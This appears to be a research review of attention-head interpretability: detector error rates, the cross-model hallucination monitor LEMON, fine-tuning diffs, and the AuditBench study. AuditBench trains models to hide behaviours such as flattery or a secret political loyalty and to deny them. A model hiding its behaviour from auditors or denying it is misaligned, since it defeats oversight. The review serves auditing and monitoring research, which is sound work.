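Running more detectors produces more false labels. With 20 detectors, each with a specificity of 95%, a head that belongs to none of the 20 types gets one false label on average.

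These rates are invented because measuring real ones requires a set of heads whose types are already known. Comparing two detectors can't replace that set. Two retrieval detectors share only 36% of their heads in Qwen2.5-7B, so at least one is missing heads or flagging wrong ones, but the overlap doesn't show which. Ablating each head would be an independent check, though it would miss heads that have backups.

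Finally, a label has to predict what the head will do on new text. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a common test of this for other parts of a model. A language model reads a text and a component's description, then predicts how active the component will be at each token. The description's score is based on the correlation between the predicted and real activity. In an early study of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A high score can also reflect the language model's skill at guessing patterns.

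Less of this work has focused on attention heads. Feldhus and Kopf list 16 studies that describe model parts in words, and only two cover heads: MAPS and a study of heads that activate particular neurons. Even a description that passes the test may cover only one of a head's functions. For example, "measures line width" describes one function of a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that also joins split years.

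### A monitor that ignores head order

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' system, LEMON, detects failures from attention patterns without any head labels. It learns from several models and then runs on one it has never been trained on, whereas such monitors are usually trained on labelled examples from each model they monitor.

The researchers first checked whether heads at the same address behave alike. For each head, they computed how much it looks back at the prompt while the model writes a token:

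$$\rho = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{prompt}} + \bar{A}_{\text{response}}}$$

The ratio is a head's average attention per prompt token, divided by the sum of that average and its average attention per earlier response token. If the two averages are 0.004 and 0.012, the ratio is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.012) = 0.25. A low ratio suggests a possible hallucination, because the model is relying on its own text more than on the source.

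The correlation of 0.04 between matching positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B comes from a single word. Asked to describe a restaurant from a table of data, both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday, although the table listed it as closed on Mondays. The researchers compared the two models' ratios at the word "Sunday", then repeated the comparison for 104 hallucinated words that the models had in common. The correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19, so the first result was typical.

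The heads may still have counterparts at other locations, and LEMON is designed so that a head's location doesn't matter. Suppose three heads give a certain token 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of their attention, and a classifier has learned to use only the first head. If another model has the same heads in the order 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, the classifier's input would be 0.1 instead of 0.9. Averaging the squares of all three values gives about 0.29 in either order.

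LEMON uses a learned version of such a rule. It treats the text as a graph in which tokens are nodes and attention links them. Each link holds the attention values of all heads, and each node holds the probability that the model gave to its token. One variant, called per-cell, applies the same small neural network to each head separately and averages the results over all heads and layers. The other lets heads and layers exchange information, regardless of the order of heads within a layer. It also treats a shift in layer numbers as unimportant, which is only an approximation because layers run in a fixed sequence.

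### Results on 16 models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each had been the test model. The task was to find hallucinated tokens in summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random hallucinated token gets a higher score than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%. These are the averages over all six models:

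| Method | Use of heads | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | By address | 51.5 |
| Lookback ratios after alignment | By matched position | 57.1 |
| LEMON without its order-independent design | By address | 58.7 |
| Token probabilities | None | 59.8 |
| LEMON with token probabilities only | None | 64.5 |
| LEMON per-cell without token probabilities | In any order | 65.6 |
| LEMON with exchange between heads | In any order | 67.8 |
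| LEMON per-cell | In any order | 69.4 |

The researchers then applied the trained monitors to ten further models, using questions that the models had to answer from memory. LEMON per-cell averaged 67.7, compared with 53.8 for token probabilities. The highest score was 79.4, on SmolLM2-1.7B, and LEMON also did well on Pythia models. Neither family was in the training set, so the transfer doesn't depend on training with models from the same family. But token probabilities did better than LEMON on Phi-4-mini. The test sets were also small, with only 53 to 100 answers per model.

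LEMON also predicted whether an attempt to obtain a harmful answer would succeed, using only the prompt. The variant that exchanges information between heads had an average AUC of 65.0, compared with 58.5 for the best alternative.

These scores are well above chance but too low to rely on alone. An AUC of 69.4 means LEMON ranks a correct token as more likely to be hallucinated than an actual hallucination about 31% of the time. The hallucination labels are also imperfect. Another language model produced them for three of the six models. When the researchers checked 220 of the passages it flagged, its main error was flagging statements that the source supported.

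### Why alignment did worse

The aligned method addresses the same problem by finding each head's counterpart. It pairs layers by relative depth, then pairs the heads within them so that their average lookback ratios differ as little as possible. A simple classifier then uses the matched ratios. Alignment raised the AUC from 51.5 to 57.1, but LEMON still scored about 12 points higher.

One likely reason is that an average ratio is a poor guide to what a head does. A head that attends to names in the prompt and one that attends to numbers could both average 0.6, and the procedure would treat them as a perfect match. It also estimates the new model's averages from a single response. It pairs as many heads as it can, though some may have no good counterpart, as the retraining experiments suggested for middle layers.

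This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because LEMON also has a more powerful classifier and more information, including token probabilities and the full pattern of links. It is fairer to compare LEMON with the version that lacks its order-independent design. That version loses 9 to 11 points, which is good evidence that ignoring head order helps. A direct test of alignment would give that version aligned heads. If it then caught up with the full LEMON, the problem would be the simple classifier and not the matching.

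Attention also contributes less to LEMON's performance than the headline result suggests. LEMON scores 64.5 using only token probabilities, so adding attention gains at most 4.9 points.

Even so, LEMON shows that a monitor can use attention patterns from an unfamiliar model without anyone labelling its heads. This fits the evidence that head types recur at different positions in different models, since a shared rule would be of little use if the patterns that accompany errors differed in every model. A catalogue of head types may therefore be unnecessary for detecting a known kind of failure.

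Named types could still help explain a warning or find a problem that nobody has thought to look for. LEMON needs labelled examples of the failure, even if only from other models, and it outputs a score without explaining the cause. Bar-Shalom and colleagues suggest using LEMON to find important heads, which would give researchers somewhere to start.

### Looking for what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has copies of a model from before and after further training can also look for the heads that changed. Li and colleagues tested in four models whether a head's change is a good guide to its importance, using two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

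The study measured change by comparing each head's attention patterns before and after training, then averaging over the heads in each layer. It measured importance with edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if the signal along a connection were replaced with the signal from a damaged version of the input. It kept the 400 most important connections and added up their scores for each layer.

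The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones, and the researchers describe the relationship between change and importance as weak. Importance was also concentrated in fewer layers than change was. An auditor who inspected only the most altered layers could therefore miss the components behind the behaviour.

The study does not settle the question for individual heads, because an average can hide a large change in one of them. If one head in a layer of 32 changes by 3.2 and the others don't change, the layer's average change is 0.1, so it would rank below a layer in which every head changes by 0.2.

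The importance scores are estimates, but the researchers checked them by replacing the signals. In the model and task combinations they report, replacing the signals in the chosen connections lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The chosen connections mattered more, though replacing that many at random was also very damaging.

A list of induction heads would have been little help in finding the important heads in GPT-2 small. In Llama-2-7B, none of the important heads were induction heads after training on film reviews or on either translation dataset. Feed-forward blocks were also overrepresented among the important components relative to their number in the model, which is another reason not to audit heads alone.

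### The tools in published audits

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well different tools help an AI agent discover hidden behaviours in language models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

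Four kinds of tools gave the agent access to the model's internals:

- steering vectors, which push the model's activity in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty
- sparse autoencoders
- the logit lens, which converts activity in a middle layer into words
- activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activity in words

The agent's tools did not include head labels. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool had a second model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text. It reached 58.0% without using the target model's internals. With the internal tools, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any group of models,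 and steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, because the agent rarely used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. Head labels could easily have the same problem. If a report lists 91 heads as probably retrieval heads and fewer than half are, most of the labels would be wrong, and the agent would see no obvious link between the list and a hidden loyalty.

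In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reran earlier audits with some of the same tools, including the logit lens and activation oracles, to see whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily a tool can find it. In 19 small models with harmless quirks, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool can therefore look weak because the planting process damaged the test model.

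These two studies do not show which tools AI companies use in their own audits, but researchers could use AuditBench to test whether head labels would help. They could give the agent a list of the most active heads with their labels, and check whether it succeeds more often than when the same labels are shuffled among the heads. They would need to rerun the detectors after planting each behaviour, because the number of induction heads that Li and colleagues counted in a model varied with its training data.
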